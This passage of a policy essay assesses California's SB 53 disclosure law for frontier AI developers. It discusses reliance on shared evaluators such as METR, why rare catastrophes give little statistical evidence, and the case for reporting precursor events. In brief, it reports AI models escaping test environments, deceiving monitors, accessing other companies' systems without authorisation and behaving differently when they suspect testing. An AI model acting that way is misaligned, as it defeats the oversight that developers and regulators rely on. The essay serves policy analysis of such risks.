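Because there are few frontier developers, somebody is more likely to use what they publish. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's conscientious consumer runs out of time because hundreds of businesses give him disclosures to read, whereas a regulator could read every frontier developer's framework in a few days. The readers also include people whose job is to understand these documents, and rival developers who will notice gaps in their own tests. Brinsa's comparison of Anthropic's wording shows that at least some people read closely. One reader with access can be enough, since METR supplied most of what AP, Brinsa and others passed on.

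But relying on the same few evaluators also creates risks. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, and for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* it also examined internal models from Google and Meta. If its methods miss a danger, its assessments of all four developers may miss it too, much as the credit rating agencies all underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices.

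The larger problem is that even an expert has little to compare when the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. The first is ten times as dangerous. Yet the chance that each gets through ten years without a catastrophe is:

- first developer: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent
- second developer: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

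If a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be of either type, ten years without a catastrophe raise the chance that it is the safer one only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Diners can learn from thousands of cases of food poisoning, and New York's health department can learn from hundreds of deaths after surgery, but nobody can build up a similar record of AI catastrophes.

Expert readers therefore need data on precursors, which are events common enough to count and closely related to the harm. In mining, these include imminent danger orders, which inspectors issue before anyone dies. For AI, they could include escapes from test environments, attempts to deceive monitors and unauthorised access to other companies' systems, all of which happened repeatedly in 2026. SB 53 requires a report mainly after somebody has been hurt, so in a catastrophe the information would often come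 too late.

Frontier AI has few companies and expert readers, which mainly helps disclosures get attention. It does little about missing incidents, redacted evidence, or test results that may be distorted because a model suspected it was being tested. The same readers would be far more useful if companies had to report precursors to incidents.

### Tracing changes to the mandate

Developers have changed their conduct in 2026, but it is hard to credit SB 53 with any particular change. Many already published safety frameworks, and Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. If so, much of its effect would be to stop companies from dropping existing practices, and it did not stop four of them from weakening their promises to pause. It might still have made such changes easier to notice, because large developers must now publish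 and justify material changes to their frameworks.

Several things may have led Anthropic and OpenAI to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in September, after the hacking incidents had become public, and Altman followed. Both companies also point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". SB 53 may have helped a little, because developers must now report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, and a company would not want to report less than its rivals. Tomar found this kind of benchmarking among industrial plants, but there is no direct evidence of it here. Incidents, competition and voluntary pledges are enough to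 explain the companies' decisions without SB 53.

METR's earlier project with four developers began in February, a month after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with the mandate having prompted the project, but the companies took part voluntarily, and Meta and Google had not made the promise that Anthropic later made. The cause of OpenAI's new safety rules is clearer, since the company was responding to its own models' breakout.

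Even a better statistical study would be limited by the small number of developers. Suppose a law covered six of them and left out two similar ones, and all six then tested their models more thoroughly than either of the others. There are 28 ways to pick two companies out of eight, so chance alone would produce this result once in 28 times, or 3.6 per cent. If the law covered five and left out one, chance would put the company left out last once in six times. Even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence. There may also be no suitable company outside these laws to compare, because California, New York and Illinois have similar laws and the European Union regulates many of the same companies.

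Researchers would do better to look for conduct that only the mandate explains. The best candidate is the required regular summary of risks from models that developers use internally, since voluntary frameworks concentrated on models for release. If a developer started assessing those risks only because it had to send the summary, the law changed its behaviour even if nobody outside the state government read it. Signing the toxic release forms seems to have affected some chief executives in a similar way. The Office of Emergency Services could find out by asking each developer when it began these assessments, what it found and what it changed.
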